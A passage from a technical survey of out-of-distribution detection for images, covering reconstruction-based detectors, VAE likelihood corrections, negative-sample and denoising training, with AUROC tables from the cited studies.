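U_ID is the error that remains on ID data, and U_OOD is the error that a denoiser made for OOD data would leave on them. M is the mean squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy OOD data, so it is never negative. If the OOD data are much easier to denoise, the bracket is negative and can be larger in magnitude than M.

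For example, suppose ID and OOD values follow Gaussians with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.25, and the added noise has variance 1. The best ID denoiser multiplies each noisy value by 0.5 and leaves an error of 0.5. The best OOD denoiser would multiply each by 0.2 and leave an error of 0.2. M is 0.1125, so the gap is −0.3 + 0.1125, or about −0.19. The ID denoiser therefore has a lower error on OOD values than on ID values, even though it isn't the best denoiser for OOD values.

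Autoencoders can also fail to detect OOD images that combine familiar parts in a new arrangement. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as OOD. The AUROC was 90.2% when the held-out digit was 8, but only 53.7% for 9 and 13.1% for 1. They suggest that the network can assemble the held-out digit from strokes it has learned, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. When they blanked out the top or bottom half of MNIST digits, an autoencoder trained on whole digits had an AUROC of 52.3%, so it barely distinguished the half digits from whole ones.

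### The size of the bottleneck

The size of the code, the autoencoder's bottleneck, determines which errors the detector makes. An autoencoder with too large a code can copy almost anything, so the detector misses OOD images. If the code is too small, the autoencoder reconstructs even ID images poorly, which causes false alarms at a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold until the detector accepts 95% of ID images reduces these false alarms but lets more OOD images through.

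The range of code sizes that work can be narrow. With the digit 9 as OOD, Yoon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.6% for a code of 2 numbers, 82.5% for 8 and 52.5% for 32. The best size also varies with the data. When Graham and colleagues added a layer that shrank the code, the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST rose from 75.0% to 95.1%, but for CIFAR-10 against CelebA it fell from 75.3% to 66.4%. A developer without OOD images has no way to find the right size. *DisCoPatch* (2025) notes that earlier fixes, such as making the decoder work from stored patterns, don't fully solve the problem.

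A diffusion model has an adjustable bottleneck, because adding more noise removes more information about the image. Graham and colleagues rebuild each image from 100 noise levels and average the resulting scores, so they don't have to choose one level. This reached an AUROC of 97.9% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but most of the improvement came from using the first remedy, pretrained features, to compare the images. The AUROC was 40.2% with squared pixel error alone and 98.5% with features from AlexNet, a pretrained image classifier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a much larger diffusion model, trained on ImageNet-1K, often accurately rebuilt noisy texture images of a kind it had never trained on.

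### The same fault in VAE likelihood

If a VAE reconstructs images of house numbers well, the reconstruction term in its likelihood bound is high, and the divergence term would have to be large for the bound to be low. In practice the divergence term isn't large enough. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against the house numbers in SVHN, Yoon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 19.1% with reconstruction error alone and 18.5% with the likelihood.

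The reconstruction term is higher for some images than others even when the VAE rebuilds every image perfectly. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, U and colleagues, 2021) shows this for a decoder that outputs a continuous Bernoulli distribution for each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For a mid-grey pixel, the best distribution is flat, with a log density of 0. For a dark pixel of brightness 0.05, the distribution can concentrate near zero, and its log density at the correct value is about 2. Over the 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image, this difference could add up to almost 1,600 nats with no difference in reconstruction quality. MNIST digits are mostly black, which helps explain why a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST assigns them higher likelihoods.

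Chauhan and colleagues therefore subtract the log-likelihood that a perfect reconstruction of the same image would get. They also stretch every image to a similar contrast. Together, these changes raised the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST to 100%.

Xiao and colleagues instead retrain the encoder briefly on each test image and score the image by the gain in likelihood, which they call likelihood regret. The gain should be small for an ID image because the encoder already handles it well. Likelihood regret raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 16.1% to 87.6%, but it reached only 71.4% against CelebA, and it requires a separate optimisation for every test image.

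### Reconstruction error in a normalizing flow

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi et al., 2023) computes reconstruction error with Glow, a normalizing flow with no bottleneck. A flow f is invertible, so mapping an image x to z = f(x) and back should return x exactly. Floating-point rounding leaves a small error, which grows where the inverse stretches space strongly. Osada and colleagues argue that such stretching occurs mainly just outside the region ID images occupy.

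They add a penalty for vectors whose length is far from √d, the radius of the typical set, where d is the number of pixel values. Before inverting the flow, they move z along its own direction by λξ:

ξ = −sign(‖z‖ − √d) · ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)²

For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4 and λ is 50. A vector of length 56 moves by about 0.005, while one of length 64 moves by 1.2, which makes its reconstruction much worse.

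With CIFAR-10 as ID, the average AUROC over eleven test sets was 94.9% without the penalty and 96.3% with it, compared with 66.2% for an ordinary autoencoder. With Tiny ImageNet as ID, the penalty raised the average much more, from 79.9% to 97.4%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The tests included neither SVHN nor CIFAR-100, the two standard comparisons for CIFAR-10. The ordinary autoencoder reached 80.3% on Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD set, so low-level differences, such as those from resizing, may have made the task easier.

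### Two meanings of robustness

Four of those eleven sets contained adversarial examples, which are images with small deliberate changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. Osada and colleagues detected them with AUROCs of 92% to almost 100%. The score is robust in the sense that it works on many kinds of unfamiliar input, but these tests don't show whether it would work on images altered to fool the detector, because the attacks targeted only a classifier. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to their method might succeed.

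The diagonal example shows how such an attack works. Suppose the detector flags any point with an error above 0.02, such as (3, 3.3), whose error is 0.045. Moving each coordinate by 0.1, to (3.1, 3.2), lowers the error to 0.005, and the detector accepts the point even though it is still far from the training data. A change of the same size can turn the ID point (1, 1.1) into (0.9, 1.2), which the detector flags. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC on every benchmark and still be easy to fool.

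### What a change in training must achieve

A useful change in training has to keep the reconstruction error low on ID images and either raise it on other images or teach the model to reject them explicitly, for instance through an extra output. Some models can't keep the error low on ID images while raising it on others. The linear autoencoder's output for (100, 100) is always 100 times its output for (1, 1), so if it reconstructs (1, 1) exactly, it also reconstructs (100, 100) exactly.

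A nonlinear autoencoder can avoid reconstructing points far from its training data. If it limits its code to at most 1.2, it rebuilds the training points exactly as before but turns (100, 100) into (1.2, 1.2), with an error of about 19,500. The versions with and without the limit have the same training loss, so ordinary training doesn't favor the one with the limit. Favoring it requires examples from outside the ID data. The developer doesn't know what the OOD images will be, so training must use substitutes, such as altered outputs of the model itself or altered ID images that the model learns to restore.

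The substitutes must also cover the regions where the model fails. An autoencoder that learned the upper limit from points like (100, 100) would still reconstruct (−50, −50) with no error.

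## Does training against a model's own altered outputs help?

The second remedy has no standard name. "Perturbed-output training" here means any training that treats altered reconstructions or samples of the model itself as examples to reject. The alteration may be deliberate, such as noise added to an image's code before decoding, or it may just be the flaws that an imperfect generator leaves in its images. Training a model to restore altered images instead of rejecting them is a separate method. The general loss has two terms:

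L = E_ID[A(x)] + λ E_neg[R(x̃)]

The first average is over ID images x, and A(x) is small when the model accepts x, for instance by reconstructing it well. The second is over altered outputs x̃, usually called negatives, and R(x̃) is small when the model rejects x̃. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. An ordinary autoencoder has only the first term. Depending on the method, the second term raises the reconstruction error of the negatives, moves their codes away from those of ID images, or trains a separate discriminator to distinguish negatives from ID images.

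In *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) point out that training a model to reject a generator's samples makes no sense if the generator is perfect, because its samples look exactly like ID images. But they argue that real generators are rarely perfect, and that even if one became perfect, its earlier samples could have guided the model towards giving OOD images a lower likelihood.

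### A second prior for rejected images

An ordinary VAE pulls the code distribution of every training image towards the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian. The loss does not require the encoder to put other images anywhere else, so unfamiliar images may end up near the prior too. Csiszárik and colleagues add a second, negative prior p̄(z), which has the same spread but a distant mean. They minimise:

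L = −ELBO(x) + KL(q(z | x̃) ‖ p̄(z))

ELBO(x) is the VAE's usual lower bound on log p(x). The new term pulls the codes of negatives towards the negative prior, without requiring the decoder to reconstruct the negatives. At test time, the score can be the whole bound or only the divergence of an image's code distribution from the ordinary prior.

For colour images, the code has 100 dimensions and the negative prior is centred on 25 in each. An image whose code distribution exactly matches the negative prior has a divergence of ½ × 100 × 25² = 31,250 nats from the ordinary prior. That would easily outweigh the advantage of about 2,290 nats in log-likelihood that Glow gave house numbers over CIFAR-10 images.

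The negatives can come from another dataset or from the VAE's own decoder. In preliminary tests, the decoder's ordinary samples sometimes gave too weak a signal, so Csiszárik and colleagues added a term to the decoder's loss alone:

KL(q(z | x̂) ‖ p(z))

Here x̂ is a generated image. The encoder learns to map generated images to the negative prior, while the decoder learns to generate images that the encoder maps to the ordinary prior. This competition should make the negatives harder to recognise as training goes on.

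The table gives AUROCs for the divergence score with decoders that output a Bernoulli distribution for each pixel. Only the first two rows are for natural images.

| ID set | OOD set | Ordinary VAE | Negatives from another dataset | Negatives from the VAE itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 29% | 90% | 81% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 87% | 100% | 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 61% | 100% | 88% |
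| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 64% | 76% | 89% |
| Handwritten letters | Fashion-MNIST | 66% | 54% | 98% |
| Handwritten letters | MNIST digits | 37% | 45% | 75% |

Negatives from another dataset work very well if the dataset is suitable, but can fail if it isn't. Pictures of clothing, used as negatives, did little to help a model trained on letters detect digits, while the model's own samples helped much more. Kirichenko and colleagues had similarly found that flows trained to separate two known datasets did not reliably detect a third.

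Training against the model's own samples can also worsen detection where the ordinary VAE already works. With SVHN as the in-distribution data, AUROC fell from 87% to 70%. With Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and a Gaussian decoder, the AUROC of the score based on the whole bound fell from 98% to 80%. The improvements on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST are somewhat optimistic, because Csiszárik and colleagues used these pairs to choose the distance between the priors.

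A further experiment shows that the method doesn't depend on poor reconstruction. Csiszárik and colleagues trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST with letters as negatives, and this time they also trained the decoder to reconstruct the letters. The VAE then reconstructed MNIST digits too, but the divergence score still separated digits from clothes with an AUROC of 100%. The divergence averaged about 16 nats for clothes and 322 for digits. For these greyscale images, the codes had ten numbers and the negative prior was centred on 8, so a perfect match to that prior would give 320. The encoder had therefore learned to place digits near the negative prior, although its only negatives in training were letters.

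Daniel and Tamar (2020), in *Soft-IntroVAE*, do without a second prior and lower the bound of generated images directly. The encoder and decoder maximise different objectives:

Encoder: ELBO(x) − (1/α) exp(α ELBO(x̂))

Decoder: ELBO(x) + γ ELBO(x̂)

The exponential weakens the penalty on samples to which the encoder already assigns a low ELBO. Its slope, exp(α ELBO(x̂)), sets each sample's weight. With α = 2, the weight is 0.37 for an ELBO of −0.5 and 0.00005 for an ELBO of −5. The earlier IntroVAE used a fixed cut-off instead, and its training was very sensitive to the cut-off's value.

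Daniel and Tamar also answer the objection about perfect samples with a proof. If the networks are flexible enough to represent any distribution and γ is small enough, training has an equilibrium at which the encoder gives the correct codes for the decoder's distribution, so the penalty need not make the encoder inaccurate. At that equilibrium, the decoder's distribution p_d minimises KL(p_data ‖ p_d) + γH(p_d), where p_data is the data distribution and H is entropy. The entropy term favours distributions with sharper edges, which may help to exclude images just outside the training data.

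They report near-perfect detection on all the tasks that Nalisnick and colleagues investigated, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN. This is better than Csiszárik and colleagues' result, but SVHN's house numbers are still a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10.

### Raising reconstruction error where it is too low

Yoon and colleagues, whose tests showed how well ordinary autoencoders rebuild grey images and house numbers, proposed the normalised autoencoder as a remedy. It turns the reconstruction error ℓ(x) into a probability density:

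p(x) = exp(−ℓ(x)/T) / Ω

T is a positive constant called the temperature, and Ω is whatever number makes the density integrate to one. If the autoencoder reconstructs many images outside the training data well, Ω is large and the density of the training images is low. Maximising the likelihood of the training images therefore discourages good reconstruction elsewhere. Computing Ω for images is impractical, but the gradient of the loss needs only samples from the model:

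∇L = (1/T) (E_ID[∇ℓ(x)] − E_model[∇ℓ(x̃)])

Each training step lowers the error on ID images and raises it on the model's samples. If the autoencoder reconstructs some unfamiliar images too well, they have high density under the model, so a good sampler will eventually produce images like them and training will raise their error. Once the model's distribution matches the data, the two effects cancel on average and training stops changing the model, so perfect samples do no harm.

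A linear example shows how this fixes the earlier failure, in which an autoencoder perfectly reconstructed a point far along the diagonal. Suppose the training points vary around their mean with a variance of 1 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it. The ordinary autoencoder has zero error everywhere on the diagonal, so its density would be constant along an infinite line and could not integrate to one.

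The normalised autoencoder reaches its highest likelihood when it reconstructs only 90% of each deviation along the diagonal, with T = 0.02. Training points then have an average squared error of 0.02, half from this shrinkage and half from their deviations across the diagonal. A point 100 units along the diagonal is reconstructed at 90, with a squared error of 100. The error now ranks points exactly as Mahalanobis distance does. Yoon and colleagues show more generally that a linear normalised autoencoder defines a Gaussian distribution, whose covariance matches that of the training data under certain conditions.

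Drawing the samples is the difficult part for images. Yoon and colleagues use Langevin sampling, which repeatedly moves an image towards lower reconstruction error and adds a little noise. Running it to convergence at every training step would take too long, so the starting point matters. They compared three starting points on MNIST, holding out each digit in turn as OOD and averaging the ten AUROCs.

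| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 67.7% |
| Normalised, sampling starts from training images | 67.9% |
| Normalised, sampling continues from earlier samples | 68.2% |
| Normalised, sampling starts from selected decoder outputs | 95.5% |

In the successful version, the sampler first searches the code space for codes whose decoded images the autoencoder reconstructs well, then decodes them and continues the search in pixel space. Short runs started from training images stay close to those images and never reach the distant ones that the autoencoder wrongly reconstructs well. Negatives near the training data were therefore almost useless, even with the same loss and sampling settings.

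The normalised autoencoder also did much better than an ordinary one on natural images:

| ID set | Training | Uniform grey | SVHN | CelebA | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.6% | 17.5% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normalised | 96.3% | 92.0% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | Ordinary | 0.5% | 10.2% | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 pixels | Normalised | 96.6% | 98.5% | 94.9% | 99.4% |

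These improvements are large and don't require a pretrained encoder. However, Yoon and colleagues used MNIST digits as OOD images to choose the model's settings, though they did not test on those digits. The results are also weaker than those of the first remedy. Mahalanobis distance on frozen DINOv3 features scored above 98% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The table includes no near-OOD sets.

A later method uses deliberate perturbation to choose where sampling starts. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, encode a training image with a separately trained autoencoder, add Gaussian noise to the code, and decode the result. Noise in the code can change an object's colour or shape, whereas noise in the pixels only makes the image grainy. The method, called MPDR, then samples images with low values of:

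E(x) + ‖z̃ − f(x)‖² / (2σ²)

E(x) is the detector's score, which is low for images it accepts. The encoder is f, the noisy code is z̃, and σ is the noise level. The first term moves the negative towards images that the detector currently accepts, and the second keeps it near the noisy code. The perturbed image is only the starting point for the negative, which changes as the detector does. MPDR also varies the noise level and can use several autoencoders with different code sizes, because larger codes yield visually more complex negatives.

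### Training a separate discriminator

The methods so far change the model that reconstructs or generates the images. In *CVAD*, a two-stage detector for medical images, Guo, Gichoya and colleagues (2021) instead train a discriminator afterwards.

The first stage trains a cascade of two VAEs on ID images. The main VAE compresses an image to 512 numbers and rebuilds its overall appearance. A second VAE, with a code of 2,048 numbers, takes features from the middle of the main encoder and decoder and rebuilds the finer details. The reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

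In the second stage, a discriminator learns to distinguish original images from both their plain reconstructions and reconstructions made after slightly perturbing the VAEs' latent parameters. The final score is the average of the rescaled reconstruction error and the discriminator's probability that the image is OOD.

| ID images | OOD images | Ordinary VAE | Cascade alone | Cascade and discriminator |
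|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest X-rays | Abnormal chest X-rays | 61.4% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| X-rays of one type of vein filter | Other types of vein filter | 52.4% | 52.9% | 58.2% |
| Benign skin lesions | Malignant skin lesions | 67.6% | 61.6% | 75.0% |
| Normal chest X-rays | Bird photographs | 75.2% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| X-rays of one type of vein filter | Bird photographs | 66.6% | 77.5% | 91.6% |
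| Benign skin lesions | Bird photographs | 71.2% | 94.3% | 99.3% |

The discriminator raised the AUROC in every row, by 5 to 13 points in the difficult medical comparisons and 5 to 14 points on birds. Even so, an AUROC of 58% to 75% is too low for medical use. For vein filters, the small training set of 196 images may partly explain the low AUROC. The birds are the only natural images in these tests and are always OOD, so the results don't show how well the method would work when the ID images are natural images.

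Guo and colleagues do not show that the perturbation helps, because they compare the full detector with the cascade alone, but not with a discriminator trained only on plain reconstructions. It is also unclear why the discriminator generalises, since it learns how an original image differs from a reconstruction, and an unfamiliar X-ray is also an original image.

Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Old is Gold*, avoid this mismatch by applying the discriminator to reconstructions at test time. They first train a denoising autoencoder G together with a discriminator, and save an early copy of the autoencoder, G_old, which reconstructs images poorly. They then freeze both autoencoders and train only the discriminator for another 75 iterations. It learns to accept original images and the reconstructions from G, and to reject the reconstructions from G_old and a set of artificial anomalies.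 To make an anomaly, they average two poor reconstructions and pass the result through the current autoencoder:

x_pseudo = G((G_old(x_i) + G_old(x_j)) / 2)

Here, x_i and x_j are two different training images. By default, 99.9% of the weight on rejected examples goes to these anomalies. A new image x counts as OOD if the discriminator's output for G(x) exceeds a threshold.

Zaheer and colleagues tested their method on natural images from Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. With one, three and five randomly chosen categories as ID, its AUROCs were 98.2%, 97.7% and 98.1%, while the best competing methods scored 94.8%, 93.8% and 92.3%. These results are encouraging for natural images, but they provide little evidence about near-OOD detection or larger ID sets, because the training sets were small and all the OOD images came from the dataset's "clutter" category.

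Their ablations used surveillance video, with pedestrians as normal and bicycles, skateboards and vehicles as anomalies.

| Training of the discriminator | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First phase only | 92.9% |
| Second phase without artificial anomalies | 95.1% |
| Second phase without G_old's reconstructions | 95.9% |
| Artificial anomalies not passed through G | 88.5% |
| Full method | 98.1% |

Omitting the last pass through G made the detector worse than having no second phase. At test time, the discriminator receives only outputs of G, so it needs to learn what G's reconstructions of strange images look like. Without the last pass, it trains on the averaged images themselves, which are strange in a different way.

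The second phase also made the detector more stable. With the first phase alone, the AUROC varied a lot from one epoch to the next, but a few iterations of the second phase brought it to a similar level whichever epoch it started from. The choice of early copy also mattered little. This helps developers who have no OOD images and so can't tell which epoch gives the best detector.

### Do the negatives have to resemble the OOD images?

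A discriminator trained on one kind of negative can rate other unfamiliar images as more familiar than ID images. Suppose a single feature is centred on 0 for ID images and on 1 for altered outputs, with the same Gaussian spread. The best discriminator between them gives higher OOD scores to larger values. It would correctly flag an unfamiliar image at 5 but rate one at −5 as more familiar than almost all ID images.

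Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found failures of this kind in two detectors that train on altered input images rather than altered model outputs. The first is the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues, whose second model trains on altered images. The other, random network distillation (RND), uses two fixed random networks. A third network learns to match the first on clean ID images and the second on altered ones, and the score is its distance from the first.

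Choi and colleagues trained both detectors on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CelebA faces at nine levels of brightness. The table gives AUROCs for some of these levels and for SVHN at normal brightness. ROSE is their own score, which needs no altered images.

| Detector | Alteration in training | CelebA, 0.2 times brightness | CelebA, normal | CelebA, 1.8 times brightness | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
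| Likelihood ratio | Gaussian blur | 94.1% | 45.8% | 0.4% | 94.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | Random pixels | 1.0% | 33.3% | 87.0% | 5.0% |
| RND | Gaussian blur | 5.3% | 55.4% | 91.7% | 93.9% |
| RND | Random pixels | 1.0% | 57.7% | 95.0% | 14.7% |
| ROSE | None | 95.4% | 77.8% | 97.6% | 90.7% |

The SVHN results fit the one-feature example well. Blurring makes CIFAR-10 images smoother, and SVHN's house numbers are smooth, so detectors trained to reject blur also reject house numbers. Replacing random pixels makes the images noisier, so detectors trained with this alteration rank the smooth house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. The alterations leave overall brightness roughly unchanged, so training doesn't determine how the detectors respond to darker or brighter faces. Over the nine brightness levels, the two detectors averaged between 39% and 56% with each of four alterations,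 compared with 88% for ROSE.

ROSE measures how much the model's parameters would have to change to fit the test image, relative to the changes needed to fit ID images. It also had failures, such as a score of only 52.6% for a VAE on CIFAR-10 against LSUN scenes. Choi and colleagues conclude that detectors should not be trained on outliers at all. Their experiments support this for fixed alterations of the input, but they did not test methods that use the model's own outputs.

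Other experiments suggest that how the negatives are produced matters a lot. Csiszárik and colleagues tested several kinds with Fashion-MNIST as ID and MNIST as OOD. Using the divergence score, their ordinary VAE had an AUROC of 61%. Pure noise as negatives gave 56%, training images with added Gaussian noise gave 70%, and the VAE's own adversarial samples gave 88%. The researchers explain that the encoder recognises noise too easily to learn much from it. None of the methods described here simply adds noise to a finished decoder output, and this result suggests that doing so would help little.

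The normalised autoencoder gives the clearest evidence. Its negatives helped only when the sampler searched for images that the model wrongly reconstructed well, wherever they were. Because these negatives come from the model's own errors, they don't have to resemble a particular OOD set. But the sampler can miss some of those errors, and nothing specifically directs it toward the subtle differences between closely related classes. Neither Csiszárik and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues, who studied the normalised autoencoder, tested CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

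More recent methods generate negatives with a separate model. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) produces outliers with gradient-based sampling. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, which learns a text-conditioned latent space from the ID data, picks low-likelihood points in it, and turns them into realistic images with a diffusion model. Training on these images gave competitive results on common benchmarks. Unlike blur and noise, these methods can produce negatives whose content differs from that of ID images. But if the diffusion model was trained on a large general collection, that collection may already include the OOD classes. Pretrained encoders have the same problem.

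## Does training a model to undo perturbations help?

The methods in the previous section use altered images as examples to reject. A model can also receive an altered image and learn to return the clean original. It should succeed on ID images, because it has learned what they look like, and fail on unfamiliar ones, so a large remaining error marks an image as OOD. If c(x) is the perturbed version of an ID image x, and R is the model, the basic loss is:

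L = E_ID[‖R(c(x)) − x‖²]

Every target here is an ID image, so the loss has no rejection term to balance against the rest.

The linear example, in which an ordinary autoencoder perfectly rebuilds a point 100 units along the diagonal, shows why training a model to undo perturbations can help. Suppose the training points again have a variance of 1 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it, and training adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 in each direction. The best model multiplies each deviation by v/(v + 0.1), where v is the variance of the data in that direction, so the factor is 0.91 along the diagonal and 0.09 across it. The model then reconstructs a clean point 100 units along the diagonal at 91 units, with a squared error of about 83, while the average squared error for clean training points is 0.017. At this noise level, the error ranks points exactly as Mahalanobis distance does.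 Weaker noise would give more weight to the low-variance direction, and stronger noise would treat the two directions more equally.

Simple out-of-distribution images remain a problem because even the best possible denoiser can restore them more accurately than in-distribution images. A detector therefore needs both a suitable training task and a suitable score.

### Restoring lossy images

Liu and Zeng (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, train a VAE on damaged images with the originals as targets. They shrink each 32 by 32 image to 8 by 8 by keeping one pixel from each block of 16, then enlarge it again by repeating those pixels. The loss is the usual VAE loss, except that the encoder receives the lossy image:

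L = −E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x_lossy) ‖ p(z))

The codes z come from q(z | x_lossy). The score starts from the reduction in error, where e is the reconstruction error and x′ is the VAE's output:

e(x, x_lossy) − e(x, x′)

A large reduction in error should indicate an ID image. But the damage changes a high-contrast image more, so there is more error to remove. Suppose an ID image's error falls from 10 to 4 and a high-contrast OOD image's error falls from 30 to 22. The OOD image has the larger reduction, 8 compared with 6, although the VAE has undone only about a quarter of the damage. Liu and Zeng therefore add a correction, λ(C(x) − C(x_lossy)), where C is the size of the image as a PNG file and λ is a weight. This raises the score of detailed images, which lose more bytes when damaged. They omit the correction when the error increases.

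The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID. Likelihood regret is Xiao and colleagues' score, which retrains the encoder on each test image.

| OOD set | VAE likelihood | Likelihood regret | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 20.9% | 91.2% | 95.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 73.8% | 62.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 83.3% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| MNIST | 0.0% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.2% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
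| Uniform images | 1.5% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

Error reduction has the best average of the eight methods that Liu and Zeng compared, at 88.6%, though likelihood regret is only 0.1 points behind. Error reduction is much faster, scoring 187 images per second while likelihood regret scores about one. Both averages are inflated because four of the seven OOD sets are easy ones (digits, clothing, flat colour and noise). On CelebA and LSUN, error reduction did worse than the plain likelihood it was meant to improve on. With CelebA faces as the ID set, at 128 by 128 pixels, error reduction averaged 98.6% against OOD sets of scenes, textures, and plants and animals, compared with 95.2% for VAE likelihood.

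The restoration training seems to help. When Liu and Zeng gave lossy images to an ordinary VAE and applied the same score, the CIFAR-10 average was 52.3%. Retraining only that VAE's decoder to restore the originals, with the encoder fixed, raised the average to 87.2%. But the score also depends on the file-size correction, and the score did worst when λ was zero. An ordinary VAE may often fail to reduce the error, which switches the correction off, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of training.

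The kind of damage made a large difference. Smooth (bilinear) interpolation gave an average of 69.6%, and hiding 75% of the image gave 86.5%. Shrinking by a factor of 16 instead of 4 gave 78.0%. Liu and Zeng compared these options on the same OOD sets they used for the main results, which a developer without OOD images could not do.

Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence in medical imaging. In *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection*, they trained denoising autoencoders on healthy brain scans. Independent noise in each pixel worked poorly, but noise generated on a 16 by 16 grid and smoothly enlarged to 128 by 128 worked well. One likely reason is that a network can remove pixel noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, but to remove a larger blotch it must have learned something about what a healthy brain looks like. The best grid size for brain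 scans may not suit photographs, where the unfamiliar object may fill the whole image.

### Learning which noise to remove

Instead of choosing the damage in advance, Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, train a second network to find it. The generator G produces noise for each ID image x, which gives a "pseudo-anomaly", x_p = x + G(x). The autoencoder F learns to turn the pseudo-anomaly back into the original:

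Loss for F: ‖F(x_p) − x‖²

Loss for G: ‖F(x_p) − x_p‖² − λ‖G(x)‖²

Both losses are averaged over the pixels. The first term of the generator's loss is small when the autoencoder F copies the pseudo-anomaly accurately, and the second favours strong noise. Together they train the generator G to produce strongly altered images that F still reconstructs too well. F receives these pseudo-anomalies for a fraction of the training images, and for the rest it receives clean images and learns to reproduce them.

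In the diagonal example, if x is the training point (1, 1), the generator G can add (99, 99) to reach (100, 100), which the ordinary autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. The generator's first term is then zero and its second is very favourable. The next update of F pulls its output for (100, 100) back towards (1, 1). This raises the reconstruction error there, so training moves G towards other points that F reconstructs too well. Training a normalised autoencoder also involves finding images that it reconstructs too well, but it only raises their error, whereas here F learns to map each one to a specific clean target.

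At test time, the detector discards G and uses the ordinary reconstruction error of F. The table gives AUROCs. For CIFAR-10, each class in turn is ID while the other nine are OOD, and the AUROC is the average over the ten classes. The other three datasets are surveillance videos.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 60.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 71.3% |
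| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 63.2% | 93.3% | 81.6% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | 61.9% | 93.0% | 82.1% | 71.9% |
| Learned noise | 67.8% | 94.6% | 83.2% | 73.2% |

Learned noise beat fixed noise on every set, and the gain was largest on natural images. Detection there is harder than separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers, because ID and OOD images come from the same collection and differ only in class. Even so, an AUROC of 68% is too low for a useful detector. The best λ also varied with the data. Astrid and colleagues recommend at most 0.1 for general use, but they used 10 for their CIFAR-10 result because stronger noise worked better there.

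### Distorting the code

The perturbation can also act on an image's code. Khazaie, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection with Adversarially Learned Perturbations of Latent Space*, add a network called an adversarial distorter. It receives the same image x as the encoder f and outputs a vector a(x), which the method adds to the code before the decoder g rebuilds the image. They describe the training in words, which amount to:

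min over f and g, max over a: E_ID[‖g(f(x) + a(x)) − x‖²]

The distorter is trained to maximize the reconstruction error, and the autoencoder learns to cancel its effect. To keep the distorter from dominating, Khazaie and colleagues update it only once every few epochs. The autoencoder learns to cancel distortions only for ID images, so a distorted OOD code should decode into something that resembles an ID image, leaving a large error. Unlike Astrid and colleagues' generator, the distorter can also run at test time.

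On MNIST, with each digit in turn as ID, the average AUROC of Khazaie and colleagues' method was 97.7%, compared with 95.4% for an ordinary autoencoder and 96.0% for one trained with random noise. On Fashion-MNIST it was 92.9%, about the same as the 92.8% of a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data. On surveillance video from the UCSD dataset it was 98.2%, about the same as the 98.1% of Zaheer and colleagues' *Old is Gold*. Khazaie and colleagues did not test the method on a standard set of natural photographs.

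These margins are small, and some of them could come from how Khazaie and colleagues chose their models. They used 150 outliers to pick the best training epoch. They also computed three scores (the ordinary error, the error with the distorter switched on, and the average of the two) and reported whichever was best.

### Reconstruction with diffusion models

Diffusion models also learn to undo noise. At each of 100 noise levels, Graham and colleagues measure a diffusion model's reconstruction error on pixels and on AlexNet features. They convert each of the 200 errors to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the mean for held-out ID images, and average the z-scores to get the OOD score.

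This gave excellent results on some pairs of image sets. With CelebA as ID, the AUROC was 99.0% against CIFAR-10 and 100% against SVHN. But with CIFAR-10 as ID, it was 68.5% against CelebA, below a plain autoencoder's 75.3%.

Graham and colleagues also used upside-down copies of the ID images as OOD images. This is a good test of whether a detector responds to more than low-level features, because turning an image upside down doesn't change its colours or smooth patches.

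| ID set, with upside-down copies as OOD | Glow likelihood | Autoencoder | Diffusion reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 57.9% | 53.2% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 55.5% | 59.0% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 50.1% | 63.2% |
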